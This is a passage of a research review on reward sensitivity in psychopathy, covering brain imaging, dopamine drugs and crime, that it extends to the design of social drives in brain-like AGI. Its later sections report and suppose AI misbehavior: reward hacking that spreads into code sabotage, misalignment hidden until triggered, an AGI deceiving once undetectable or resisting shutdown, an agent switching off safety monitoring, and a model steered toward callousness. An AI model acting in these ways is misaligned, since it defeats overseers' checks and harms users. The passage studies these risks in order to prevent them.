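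In the first round, both groups were guessing and pressed for most of the losing drawings. In later rounds, the healthy youths almost stopped making this mistake, averaging 0.05 errors per round. The youths with psychopathic traits averaged 1.15.

These youths also had a weaker response to winning in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps represent what a choice is worth. Their response to losing in that region was similar to that of the healthy youths. In the first round, when every outcome was new, they also had a weaker response in the caudate. If their brains responded too strongly to reward and very little to punishment, the results should have been nearly the opposite. However, 10 of the 15 also had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which none of the healthy youths had, so psychopathic traits may not be responsible for the difference.

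*Meta-Analysis of fMRI Studies of Disruptive Behavior Disorders* pooled 24 studies, comparing 338 youths who had behavior disorders or conduct problems with 298 typically developing youths. The first group had less activity in several frontal regions and in the ventral caudate, which lies next to the nucleus accumbens. This is only indirect evidence about reward, because the pooled studies also tested emotion and reasoning.

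A much larger study, *Reward Processing in Children With Disruptive Behavior Disorders and Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Hawes, Waller and colleagues, 2021), separated reward anticipation from reward receipt. It used data from the Adolescent Brain and Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which recruited 11,874 children aged 9 and 10. At that age, drug use is unlikely to explain a difference between groups. The children did the monetary incentive delay task for prizes of up to $5. From the 995 children with behavior disorders, the researchers singled out 198 with high callous traits and 276 with none.

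While waiting for a chance to win, children with behavior disorders but no callous traits had a weaker response in the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, than typically developing children, but those with high callous traits did not. This result fits poorly with the approach account, which should apply best to children who misbehave without being callous. However, 77% of the group without callous traits had oppositional defiant disorder and only 16% had conduct disorder, so many of them were defiant rather than seriously antisocial.

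When the outcome appeared, both groups had a stronger response in the nucleus accumbens than typically developing children. Buckholtz and colleagues had found the reverse in adults, with a link to impulsive antisociality during anticipation and no clear link during receipt. The finding in children is also ambiguous because Hawes and colleagues compared winning with missing a win, so a large difference could reflect a strong response to the money or a sharp reaction to missing it. The latter would fit the model in *Raging Hormones*, in which disappointment leads to frustration and aggression.

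Data from the same ABCD children do not clearly support punishment insensitivity either. According to Murray and colleagues, a separate analysis found no significant difference in response to loss between children with and without behavior disorders.

Murray and colleagues did find a difference when they gave a version of the task to 128 adolescents, who were about 16 on average and mostly from low-income families. More antisocial adolescents had less activity in frontal and parietal regions after a loss, especially if they were also callous. These regions help people pay attention and adjust their behavior, so the result fits a failure to learn from losses. Antisocial behavior had no detectable relation to the brain's response to reward. A sample of that size would detect a correlation of .30 about 93% of the time, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

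When callousness is linked to reward response, other behavior problems may explain the link. In *The Impact of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Externalizing Tendencies on Neural Responsivity* (Huang et al., 2019), the link between callousness and the striatal response to reward disappeared after adjustment for disruptive behavior. But the study included only 29 healthy adolescents, too few to separate overlapping traits reliably.

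Children's circumstances may explain some of the disagreement. *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits* cites a study that measured how strongly the nervous system drove the heart in response to reward. Callous traits were linked to a weaker response among children with few social disadvantages, such as family poverty or time in foster care, but to a stronger response among children with many. A study that combined the two groups might find no relationship.

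Head injuries are another possible confounder, because they can also disrupt the brain's reward circuits. In Carr, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025), *Neural reward processing among children with conduct disorder*, 252 of the 840 ABCD children classed as having conduct disorder had also had a mild brain injury.

Delinquent youths don't always chase rewards. In *Differential processing of risk and reward in delinquent and non-delinquent youth*, 23 delinquent youths took fewer risks and earned fewer rewards than 27 non-delinquent youths. One small experiment can't rule out a strong drive for reward outside the laboratory, but it shows that delinquency and risk-taking for reward are not the same thing.

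### Does the response predict later behavior?

A scan of a 10-year-old who already has conduct disorder still cannot show whether the stronger reward response or the disorder came first. Researchers need to measure the reward response before the disorder develops and then see how the child turns out.

Huang and colleagues describe a study that compared 16- to 19-year-olds whose disruptive behavior had begun early and continued with others who had stopped and with healthy controls. Those who had continued had a weaker ventral striatum response to winning money than both other groups. But the scans came after years of disruptive behavior, so the weak response could as easily have been a result of that behavior as a cause.

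Tielbeek, van der Hooft and colleagues (2023), in *The association between delinquent peer affiliation and disruptive behavior*, used the same Dutch project to ask whether delinquent friends are a worse influence on people with a strong reward response. They scanned 126 participants at an average age of 17.7, all of whom had first been arrested before age 12. Those with more delinquent friends had more symptoms of behavior disorder, and the link was stronger in participants whose ventral striatum responded strongly to reward.

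Reward sensitivity could plausibly do harm in this way. A teenager who responds strongly to rewards might work hard at school if that earns praise, or steal if that impresses his friends. But disruptive teenagers also choose disruptive friends, and the study did not measure the reward response before the friendships formed. Later analyses found the link between delinquent friends and symptoms only in males.

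The clearest longitudinal result concerns drug use rather than crime. *Blunted ventral striatal responses to anticipated rewards foreshadow problematic drug use* followed novelty-seeking adolescents from age 14 to 16 and compared those who developed a drug problem with others who had been similar at 14, including in their drug use. At 14, the future problem users had a weaker response in the right ventral striatum when anticipating large rewards, relative to small ones. They were also more impatient for money. The brain measures predicted later problems at least as well as the psychological measures.

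The weak response came before the drug problem, so heavy drug use cannot have caused it. The result fits Cloninger's idea of reward seeking as compensation better than it fits reward hypersensitivity. *Blunted reward-related striatal activity and behavioral disinhibition*, a 2026 paper on cannabis and e-cigarettes, offers a similar explanation, in which people who get little from mild rewards prefer immediate and more intense ones.

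But the adolescents in the drug study were all novelty seekers. As a group, they may have responded to reward more strongly than other teenagers, even though those at greatest risk responded less strongly than the rest of the group. Drug problems and antisocial behavior also overlap only partly.

None of these studies found that a strong reward response in childhood predicted later antisocial behavior, so there is no effect size to report for the theory's most important prediction. The ABCD Study could provide one because it is following its participants into early adulthood.

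A child's brain response may not predict whether treatment works, either. *Boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* (Byrd, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) compared 37 boys with conduct problems to 27 other boys. Those with conduct problems were less sensitive to punishment, whether or not they had callous traits, and their brain responses to reward and punishment were unrelated to how much they improved with treatment.

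### Levodopa and the price of a shock

Drug experiments avoid the problem of timing because the researchers make the change themselves. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports two double-blind experiments with healthy volunteers. In one, 86 people took either a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. In the other, 89 people took either a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin.

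Each volunteer then made 172 choices in the task that trades money against shocks to oneself or a stranger. At the end, the computer carried out one of these choices. Volunteers had to act to increase the number of shocks on some trials and to reduce it on others, so the researchers could distinguish a change in values from a tendency to press too hastily.

If levodopa had simply made money more attractive, people would have accepted less money per shock, whether the shock went to them or to a stranger. In the citalopram experiment, volunteers on placebo wanted about 35p for each shock to themselves and 44p for each shock to a stranger. Doubling the weight they gave to money would halve those prices, to about 18p and 22p.

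Levodopa did not significantly change harm aversion for the self or for the stranger, and the two estimates moved slightly in opposite directions. It did reduce the difference between harm aversion for the self and for the stranger (P = .04). People on placebo were more reluctant to shock a stranger than themselves, while people on levodopa showed no significant difference. Over the whole experiment, people on levodopa gave the stranger about 10 more shocks than people on placebo.

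This result supports a link between dopamine and selfish choices, but not one that works through a stronger desire for money. It is also fragile, because the corresponding effect in the raw choices was not significant (P = .08). With about 43 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest effect of levodopa on the appeal of money.

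Crockett and colleagues suggest that levodopa may have made people more certain about how a stranger would feel, and so less cautious. People usually decide more slowly for a stranger than for themselves, and levodopa reduced this slowing. Alternatively, people may have felt relieved that the shocks would go to someone else, and extra dopamine may have turned that relief into a stronger urge to pursue the money.

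Citalopram had a larger effect, raising the price of a shock from 35p to 60p for the self and from 44p to 73p for a stranger. Both prices rose by about 70%, as they would if people gave more weight to all pain or less weight to money. So the drug that acts on serotonin was the one that changed choices as a weaker appetitive drive would. The researchers attribute the change to a greater dislike of harm, but the prices alone cannot establish that.

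Levodopa doesn't always make people more reward-driven in other tasks. People normally learn to act more easily when acting earns a reward than when it avoids a punishment. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, an experiment with 90 volunteers, levodopa reduced this difference. If the drug mainly strengthened the pull of reward, the difference should have grown.

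### Generosity when dopamine rises or falls

Other researchers have tested dopamine drugs by asking healthy people to divide money between themselves and someone else. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* reviews three of these experiments:

| Drug | Main effect on dopamine | Participants | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramipexole, 0.35 mg | Stimulates dopamine receptors | Women | Less with people close to them, more with distant people |
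| Tolcapone, 200 mg | Slows the breakdown of dopamine | Healthy adults | Same total, but more equal divisions |
| Amisulpride, 400 mg | Blocks dopamine receptors | Women | Less with people close to them |
| Amisulpride, 400 mg | Blocks dopamine receptors | Men | More with people close to them |

Women shared less with people close to them after taking pramipexole, which stimulates dopamine receptors, and also after taking a drug that blocks them. The title of the pramipexole paper, *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women*, mentions only the first result. If more dopamine simply made people greedier, the two drugs should have had opposite effects.

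Dose may be part of the explanation. A small dose of a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors may act mainly on autoreceptors and so reduce dopamine release, while a small dose of a blocking drug may increase it. The samples are also small. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* describes an amisulpride experiment with the same dose and 56 volunteers, 27 of them women. Each person took the drug in one session and a placebo in another, which makes the comparison between drug and placebo more precise, but any comparison between the sexes still relies on fewer than 30 people of each sex.

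Sharing games also cannot distinguish a stronger desire for money from less concern for others, so choices that require effort are more informative. In *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, patients chose whether to exert effort for themselves or for an anonymous stranger, once on their dopamine medication and once off it. The medication made them more willing to work for the stranger, relative to working for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra dopamine always favors selfish motives, though restoring dopamine in people who lack it may have different effects from raising it in people with normal levels.

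Blocking dopamine can also change what people learn about each other. In *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs*, 76 men took part in a test of sulpiride, another blocking drug. Men on the drug changed their beliefs about a partner's trustworthiness more readily. They also reciprocated their partner's trust more when they played repeatedly, but not in single rounds, which suggests that the drug did not make them more generous in general.

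### Compulsions in Parkinson's disease

Some patients treated for Parkinson's disease show a more dramatic increase in appetite for rewards. Doctors treat the disease with levodopa and with dopamine agonists, drugs such as pramipexole that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients on agonists begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of such behavior.

Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, surveyed 3,090 patients. At least one of these four problems affected 17.1% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of the rest. The difference does not prove that the drugs are responsible, because doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are also more prone to compulsions. But the behavior often subsides after doctors reduce the dose, which makes the case for a causal effect much stronger.

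For the approach account, these patients are the best human example of how a stronger drive alone could make someone harm people he cares about, because most of them presumably had ordinary affection and guilt before treatment. A patient who secretly spends the family's savings on gambling may feel terrible about it and still go back the next day. In the weighted-choice model, his *a* has risen for certain rewards while his *s* has stayed much the same.

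This evidence is still indirect. The drugs usually cause a compulsion, not a pattern of violence, manipulation and indifference to victims. Most patients on dopamine agonists develop none of the four problems, so the drug must interact with something else, such as personality or the way the disease has damaged the brain. Researchers would also need to test patients' sympathy before and after treatment, because the drug could change that too.

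Some patients instead give their money away, which the review of sharing experiments calls "reckless generosity" in its title. If dopamine drugs are responsible, they may strengthen the drive to pursue whatever a person already finds rewarding, including giving. A stronger appetitive drive would then make people more antisocial only when the rewards they want conflict with other people's interests.

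### Why opposite drugs can both reduce crime

Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012), in *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality*, used Swedish national registers to follow 25,656 people with ADHD and compare periods when the same person was taking medication with periods when they were not. During medicated periods, the crime rate was 32% lower in men and 41% lower in women. This suggests that stimulants such as methylphenidate and amphetamine, which increase dopamine signaling, reduce antisocial behavior, whereas a simple "too much dopamine" theory predicts that they make it worse.

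Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of stable differences such as upbringing, but not of changes over time. For example, a personal crisis may lead someone both to stop taking medication and to start committing crimes. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the *BMJ*, instead compared people who started medication after an ADHD diagnosis with people who did not. Among 148,581 people, medication was associated with a 13% lower rate of first offenses and a 25% lower rate when repeat offenses were included. These smaller figures may be closer to the true effect, although this design is more vulnerable to lasting differences between people who accept treatment and people who refuse it.

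Antipsychotics, which block dopamine receptors, are also associated with less crime. Fazel and colleagues (2014), in *Antipsychotics, mood stabilisers, and risk of violent crime*, studied 82,647 Swedish patients and found that violent crime was 45% lower while patients were taking antipsychotics than while the same patients were not.

The two sets of results can both be right for several reasons, the most obvious being that the patients differ. Stimulants may help a person with ADHD stop and think, while antipsychotics may relieve the delusions that make another person feel threatened. Both drugs could have these effects without changing how much the patient wants money.

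The drugs also affect more than reward. Stimulants increase noradrenaline as well as dopamine, and act in the prefrontal cortex, where they can improve attention and self-control. Antipsychotics can make people sedated or stiff. In *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, a 2025 experiment with about 30 people, amisulpride caused restlessness, stiffness and flattened emotional expression, but had no significant effect on ratings of motivation and pleasure. A drug with these effects could reduce violence without reducing a person's desire for what they gain from it.

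The timing of dopamine release may also matter. In the theory of "wanting," a cue attracts a person by triggering a burst of dopamine that stands out from the background level. Raising dopamine and blocking it could therefore both make a tempting cue less powerful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the background is 10 units and a cue adds 10, doubling the level. If a stimulant raises the background to 15, autoreceptors may respond by cutting the burst to 5, so the cue raises the level by only a third. An antipsychotic could weaken the same signal by blocking the receptors that detect it. This is only a possible mechanism, since the register studies did not measure dopamine.

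Low dopamine might even cause aggression in some people. *Why Do They Do It?* (Mazza, Lisci and colleagues, 2025) lists dopamine deficiency among the conditions that can increase aggression. If this is right, a stimulant could help one aggressive person by correcting a shortage and do nothing for another.

A general excess of dopamine is therefore a poor explanation of antisocial behavior. The reward hypersensitivity theory can still hold if it concerns the size of the response to a possible reward rather than the overall amount of dopamine. Amphetamine illustrates the difference, because it released more dopamine in volunteers with high impulsive antisociality, yet doctors prescribe it to make people less impulsive. None of these drug studies selected people for psychopathic traits, so they cannot show whether reducing the response to reward would make a psychopathic person less dangerous.

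## Would an AGI with working social motives be unsafe if its other drives were stronger?

Programmers who built an artificial intelligence with several separate drives might be able to turn down one drive without changing anything else, which nobody can do in a person's brain. They would need to know whether a system that cares about people could still harm those people because it cares more about something else.

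An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn to do nearly any mental work a person can do. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, studies a hypothetical kind called brain-like AGI, which would learn much as the human brain does.

### A learning system with several built-in drives

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised that number. Byrnes thinks the brain uses an elaborate version of this method. One part learns how the world works so that it can predict where a plan will lead. The "critic" learns to estimate how much reward the plan will bring, and the "actor" chooses plans the critic rates highly.

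The reward function is the rule that produces the number. According to Byrnes, a person's reward function contains many built-in drives, so that eating when hungry is good, pain is bad and being admired is good. A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, and its programmers could put whatever they liked in it. Byrnes considers this choice their best opportunity to make the system safe.

An AGI's goals would develop indirectly from its drives, as people's do. Nobody is born wanting to be a wine expert, but a man may come to want it because he likes the taste of wine or because people he admires know about it. The AGI's programmers therefore could not find out exactly what it wanted by reading its reward function.

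Suppose such an AGI runs an investment fund and cheats its customers. It may lack a social drive and so give their losses little or no weight, which the weighted-choice model represents as an s close to zero. Or it may have an ordinary s and count the losses against the fraud, but have an a so large that the profit outweighs them.

An AGI might commit the same fraud whether its social drive is missing or just weaker than its desire for profit, but the fix depends on which is true. If the drive is missing, the programmers have to create one, which nobody knows how to do reliably. If it is present, they could strengthen it or weaken the desire for profit.

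### What Berg and Byrnes think is wrong in psychopathy

In a 2022 forum post about what psychopathy could teach AI developers, Cameron Berg, who now directs Reciprocal Research, traced the interpersonal-affective traits mainly to a failure to take other people's perspectives automatically, citing Drayton's dot experiment, and the impulsive-antisocial traits to poor learning from punishment, citing Blair's passive avoidance task. He thought reward seeking in psychopathy seemed unimpaired, though it might be hypersensitive.

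Berg therefore wanted developers to build AI that predicts how each possible action would affect other people, uses those predictions in every decision, and cannot skip this step. He also wanted it to learn from punishment as effectively as from reward. Most reinforcement learning combines gains and losses in a single number, but Berg expected more general systems to develop separate mechanisms for approach and avoidance, as he thought brains had, and worried that the avoidance mechanism might work badly.

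Neither experiment is strong support, because the dots may not measure perspective-taking and Blair's result about the size of punishments has not held up well. Automatic perspective-taking also gives an AI only information. An AGI that always predicted its customers' distress but gave that distress a weight of 0.01 would still cheat them. Berg recognized that the predictions had to affect how the AI valued its actions, but he did not say how strongly, and the strength of that effect determines whether other drives outweigh a social motive.

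In his reply, Byrnes objected to the word "deficit," which suggests something is broken. He compared motives to dials that everyone has but that are set unusually in some people. Someone who gets little reward from thinking about others' feelings may never develop the habit, which could explain the result with the dots. The participants in Blair's task may also have pressed the button partly because it was fun.

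Byrnes guessed that if social life has little emotional force for someone, that could produce shallow charm and a lack of guilt, and that people who are under-aroused by everything may turn to aggression and risk for stimulation. He has low confidence in this explanation. In support, he cites the psychologist Adrian Raine's statement that a low resting heart rate is the best physiological predictor of which young people will become violent criminals, and a report that stimulants improved the behavior of severely callous children.

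The idea is closer to Cloninger's theory of reward seeking as compensation than to reward hypersensitivity. The report about stimulants is weak evidence for the idea, because stimulants also improve self-control.

In later comments, Byrnes attributed sociopathy mainly to weak rewards from approval and sympathy, which is close to the low-concern account. He added that some sociopathic people may also have a strong desire for dominance, which he treats as a separate drive. In those people, this strong drive would compete with weak social motives.

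Byrnes also thinks that low arousal explains why sociopaths tend to be lazy and impulsive, and that AI researchers should not draw wider lessons from those traits. An AGI without social motives could be hardworking and patient. That would make it more dangerous than most psychopathic offenders, because it could wait for a good opportunity.

### When sympathy and approval are the strong drives

In notes from 2026, Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers copied human social drives into a brain-like AGI. He concentrates on two of them. "Sympathy Reward" makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. "Approval Reward" makes people feel good when others think well of them. With experience, it can also make them care about the opinion of an imagined judge, and so take pride in acting well when nobody is watching.

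Either drive could become dangerous if unrestrained. An AGI that wanted only to increase human pleasure might keep everyone permanently drugged, regardless of what they had wanted for their lives. One that wanted only admiration might alter people's brains to make them admire it more. So an AGI with working social motives could be unsafe even if no selfish drive outweighed them.

Byrnes hopes that the two drives can restrain each other, as they seem to in most people, with pride and respect for others' wishes keeping sympathy from going too far. He argues that very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some range in between should work. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive and that he does not know where the range is. There may be no such range, because sympathy strong enough to protect people might already be strong enough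 to override their wishes.

Power could weaken these restraints. If an AGI behaved honestly only because it might get caught, its honesty would disappear once it could deceive people without risk. In the weighted-choice model, gaining that ability lowers P, the expected punishment, without changing any of the weights.

An AGI might also care less about people's approval once it no longer needed anything from them. Byrnes thinks people mainly want to be liked by those who matter to them, for instance because those people could help or hurt them. Byrnes believes that some motives, such as pride in being honest, can survive a large difference in power, but only if the system develops them in the right way.

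An AGI with working sympathy could also learn not to use it. Byrnes suggests that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether or not to empathize with someone, partly according to which feels better. An AGI that profited from a dangerous factory might come to treat the workers as things without feelings. Its capacity for sympathy would be unchanged, but the workers would no longer trigger it, and an observer would probably conclude that the AGI had no sympathy.

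Byrnes would leave out the human drives that make an enemy's suffering enjoyable. Some people with psychopathic traits may enjoy cruelty, but an AGI without these drives would have no built-in reason to. It might also be worse at simulating what spiteful people feel, which could weaken its sympathy for them, since Byrnes thinks sympathy works partly through such simulation.

### Vulnerability and shared need

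*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (University of Southern California Dornsife, 2026) argues that current AI is sociopathic by nature because it feels nothing for others and, unlike a human sociopath, has no fear for itself. Developers can train it to respond sympathetically, but human sociopaths can also learn to do this.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio wants to give AI a sense of vulnerability. Certain internal quantities would represent the AI's health, and the AI would try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

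The proposal depends on connecting other people's welfare to the AI's own, because vulnerability alone would not be enough. An AI with its own health to protect may become selfish, and it might resist people who tried to switch it off. USC Dornsife warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could teach it to avoid detection.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested such a connection in simple simulations. Man had developed the idea of vulnerable machines with Damasio. In the simplest simulation, one agent controlled the food and could either eat or feed its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low, and food raised it again. The simulation ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

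Agents that cared only about their own energy rarely shared. Neither did agents that could also see when their partner was hungry. Agents shared reliably only when the partner's need counted as part of their own:

D = D(self) + w × D(partner)

Here D is the need the agent tries to reduce, and w is the weight it gives to its partner's need. Yoshida and Man set w at 0.5. When agents shared their partner's need but could not see it, they handed out food indiscriminately, whereas agents that could also see it fed the partner when it was hungry.

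The pattern was the same in a larger simulation, where agents had to infer their partner's state from its outward expressions. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent with the food could only observe its partner, about 2,150 when it shared the partner's need, and at least 2,600 when it did both.

These results support the idea that recognizing someone's need is different from giving it weight. They do not show that any weight above zero is enough, because Yoshida and Man tried only one positive value of w. The numbers in the simplest simulation give a rough estimate of how much weight was needed. Low energy added about 2.94 to an agent's need. An agent with high energy that fed its partner instead of eating took a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raised its own expected need by about 0.29. If the partner was hungry, the benefit was w × 2.94.

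When the weight w is 0.5, the benefit is 1.47, so an agent that looks one step ahead shares its food. When w is 0.05, the benefit is only 0.15, so the agent eats the food instead. Its social motive would still work, but it would behave much like an agent with no social motive.

### The same motives with more to gain

An AGI's other drives may not outweigh its social motives until it becomes more capable. Suppose that its aversion to harming others grows with the harm, up to a maximum of 100. At first, the most it can gain by harming people is 50, for a harm of 60, so it refrains. Later it learns to carry out larger plans and can gain 1,000 by causing a harm of 1,200. Its aversion to that harm is only 100, so it acts, even though its motives have not changed.

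The table compares this AGI with two others. One has an aversion that keeps growing with the harm. The other has the same capped aversion, but its appetite satiates, so no gain is worth more than 80 to it.

| Gain and harm | Capped aversion | Aversion that grows | Capped aversion, satiating appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 50, harm 60 | 50 against 60: refrains | 50 against 60: refrains | 50 against 60: refrains |
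| Gain 200, harm 240 | 200 against 100: acts | 200 against 240: refrains | 80 against 100: refrains |
| Gain 1,000, harm 1,200 | 1,000 against 100: acts | 1,000 against 1,200: refrains | 80 against 100: refrains |

All three behave identically when the stakes are small, so programmers who tested only small temptations could not tell which one they had built.

Human concern for others may be closer to the capped kind, since few people feel a million times worse about a million deaths than about one. Most people never get the chance to gain a lot by harming many others, so this cap matters less in them than it would in a powerful AGI.

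An aversion that grows with harm is not completely safe either. If the AGI found a plan with a gain of 1,000 and a harm of 200, it would carry it out. People accept some such trades, like building a hospital that will disturb the neighbors, but they may not want an AGI to decide which ones are worthwhile. A powerful planner would also consider many plans and choose the one that looked best, which might be the one whose harm it had most underestimated.

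Hunger shows how an appetite can weaken as it is satisfied. In Yoshida and Man's larger simulations, an agent's need is the square of its distance from an ideal energy level of 0, and its reward is 100 times the reduction in that need. A meal raises its energy by 0.1. If we ignore the small amount of energy the agent uses at each step, a meal eaten at −0.5 earns a reward of 9, and one eaten at −0.1 earns 1. A meal eaten at the ideal level earns −1 because it takes the agent past that level.

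Such an agent has no reason to eat everything in sight, but it might still gather a huge supply of food or take control of the farm to make sure it never went hungry. Limiting how much it wants now does not limit how much it will do to secure future supplies, so programmers would also have to limit its desire for certainty.

### Game-playing agents and an artificial conscience

In 2023 Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games for testing the trade-off between reward and harm. The player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. Each choice has labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other behavior. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restrictions were the best at reaching their goals in these games and behaved unethically most often.

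In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues ran similar agents on ten of the games. Every column except points gives the score as a percentage of a randomly choosing agent's score.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Harm to others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
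| Trained for points, with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, steered afterward | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |

The agent trained only for points had no social motive, so its behavior is an example of a missing motive rather than an outweighed one. Its violation count may also overstate how badly it behaved, because the benchmark counts violations over a whole game, and an agent that gets further may have more opportunities to commit them.

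The penalty, which Pan and colleagues call an artificial conscience, comes closer to testing a motive that is present. Whenever a separate program classifies an action as harmful, the agent subtracts a fixed amount from the points it expects the action to bring. The agent with the penalty earned 93% as many points as the agent trained only for points, and it committed only slightly more violations than an agent choosing actions at random. In these games, then, an agent could avoid most of the extra harm while giving up few points.

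However, the penalty does not grow with the harm, so this conscience is a capped aversion. If the penalty is 10 points, the agent will give up a harmful action that would earn 8 extra points but not one that would earn 15. The penalty worked well because the games rarely offered enough points to outweigh it. The result doesn't show that the penalty would restrain an agent with far more to gain.

Mujtaba and colleagues favor steering an agent after training, because developers can then change the ethical goal without retraining it. At each step, their method averages the agent's preferences with those of programs trained to recognize unethical actions. With equal weight on each, overall violations fell to the level of a random agent, but the steered agents lost most of their advantage in points. With the ethical programs in full control, an agent steered against killing killed half as often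 as the random agent and scored no better than chance. The agents' own preference for points seems to have remained, since their training had not changed, and the restraint came from the added programs.

### Hard limits instead of weights

A hard limit forbids an action no matter how large the gain. An AGI with a hard limit against killing would refuse to kill whether the gain was 1,000 or 1,000,000, so greater capability could not make the gain outweigh the limit.

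The difficulty is recognizing which actions the limit forbids. Mujtaba and colleagues' programs detected an average of 89.6% of the actions with each unethical label, which is good but leaves about one in ten undetected. Suppose an agent can think of 20 harmful ways to get what it wants. If each has an independent 10.4% chance of escaping detection, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. An agent that wants the reward badly enough to keep searching will probably find one that escapes.

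A limit on the AGI's actions also has to handle uncertainty, because almost every useful action, including driving an ambulance, has some small chance of killing someone. A limit that forbids any risk would stop the AGI from doing almost anything useful. If the limit allows some risk, such as one in a million, somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The limit also has to cover repeated actions, because taking a one-in-a-million risk a million times would probably kill someone.

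The AGI might also get around a limit without breaking it. Byrnes worries that a system that wants both to maximize pleasure and to follow society's norms might gradually change the norms until they allowed what it already wanted. He thinks a farsighted system with real pride in its conduct could notice this pattern and reject it, but a rule that checks one action at a time would not detect it.

A hard limit's effect also depends on where programmers put it. If it is only an enormous penalty during training, the AGI may learn to avoid the situations in which it was punished without adopting a general rule. If it is a separate filter, the AGI may treat it as an obstacle. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist at USC, points out that a model flexible enough to do useful things its designers did not anticipate can also do harm they did not anticipate. Hard limits are therefore most useful for a few clearly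 defined actions, and the weights on the AGI's drives still have to determine the rest of its behavior.

### Misbehavior that a strong drive does not explain

Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* describes AI misbehavior that an excessive desire for reward does not explain well. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by tricking the tests that check a program instead of writing one that works. Models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users.

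If training had only strengthened the models' desire for reward, they should have cheated more wherever cheating was rewarded. That desire would not easily explain why they helped a malicious user when there was no test to pass. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable also prevented most of the other misbehavior, even though the model still learned to cheat. The reward for cheating had not changed, so the strength of the drive cannot explain the difference. The models seem to have learned a broader lesson about how to behave, which depended on whether the cheating counted as wrong.

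Misbehavior can also spread when there is no obvious temptation. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at USC, told USC Dornsife that a few wrong answers to trivia questions can make ChatGPT produce toxic responses. One model that was told Paris is the capital of Germany began making racist remarks and talking about killing humans. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment until certain contexts trigger it. A model might then behave well in ordinary tests but badly in those contexts.

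Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tried to produce psychopathic behavior in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They used a program that separates a model's internal activity into features, each linked to a recognizable idea, and strengthened three that concerned manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences.

On a five-point scale, the model's score for callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its score for understanding emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. It became more willing to exploit colleagues and to retaliate for insults, but no more willing to deceive people. The model kept most of its ability to recognize feelings but became less concerned about them, which is similar to how the low-concern account describes psychopathic people.

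The effect was smaller than the reported 10.62 standard deviations suggests. Berg and Lulla found a difference in the model's choices far larger than would be expected in people, but this was because they compared repeated runs of one model, which gave almost the same answers each time. The average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5, so the model still mostly chose the kinder options. Turning the three features down should have made the model kinder, but it doubled the model's approval of harm that brought little benefit, from 20% to 40%. The model's answers to moral dilemmas may therefore not be a reliable measure of callousness.

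Questionnaires were no more reliable for the model than for people. When Berg and Lulla strengthened features with labels such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic," the model described itself as darker on them but made no darker choices.

None of the strengthened features was a desire for reward, so the experiment did not test whether a strong appetitive drive can outweigh intact concern for others. The steering also weakened that concern, lowering the model's score for caring about others from 5 to 4. A better test would strengthen only the desire to finish a task or earn points, confirm that the model still made an effort to help someone when nothing else was at stake, and then offer it a reward for causing harm.

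Misbehavior outside an experiment would be harder to interpret. Suppose an agent took a routine instruction as permission to switch off the safety monitoring that was slowing its work. It might have wanted to finish its task more than it wanted to respect the monitoring, or it might have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

### Where the comparison with dopamine fails

Dopamine and an AI's reward both affect learning, but dopamine also affects how strongly a person wants something at the moment a cue appears. Developers use reward to adjust a language model during training, and the finished model usually receives none while people use it. The model may have learned to pursue goals that earned reward, but it then has no incoming reward to be hypersensitive to. A brain-like AGI that kept learning throughout its life would resemble a person more closely in this respect.

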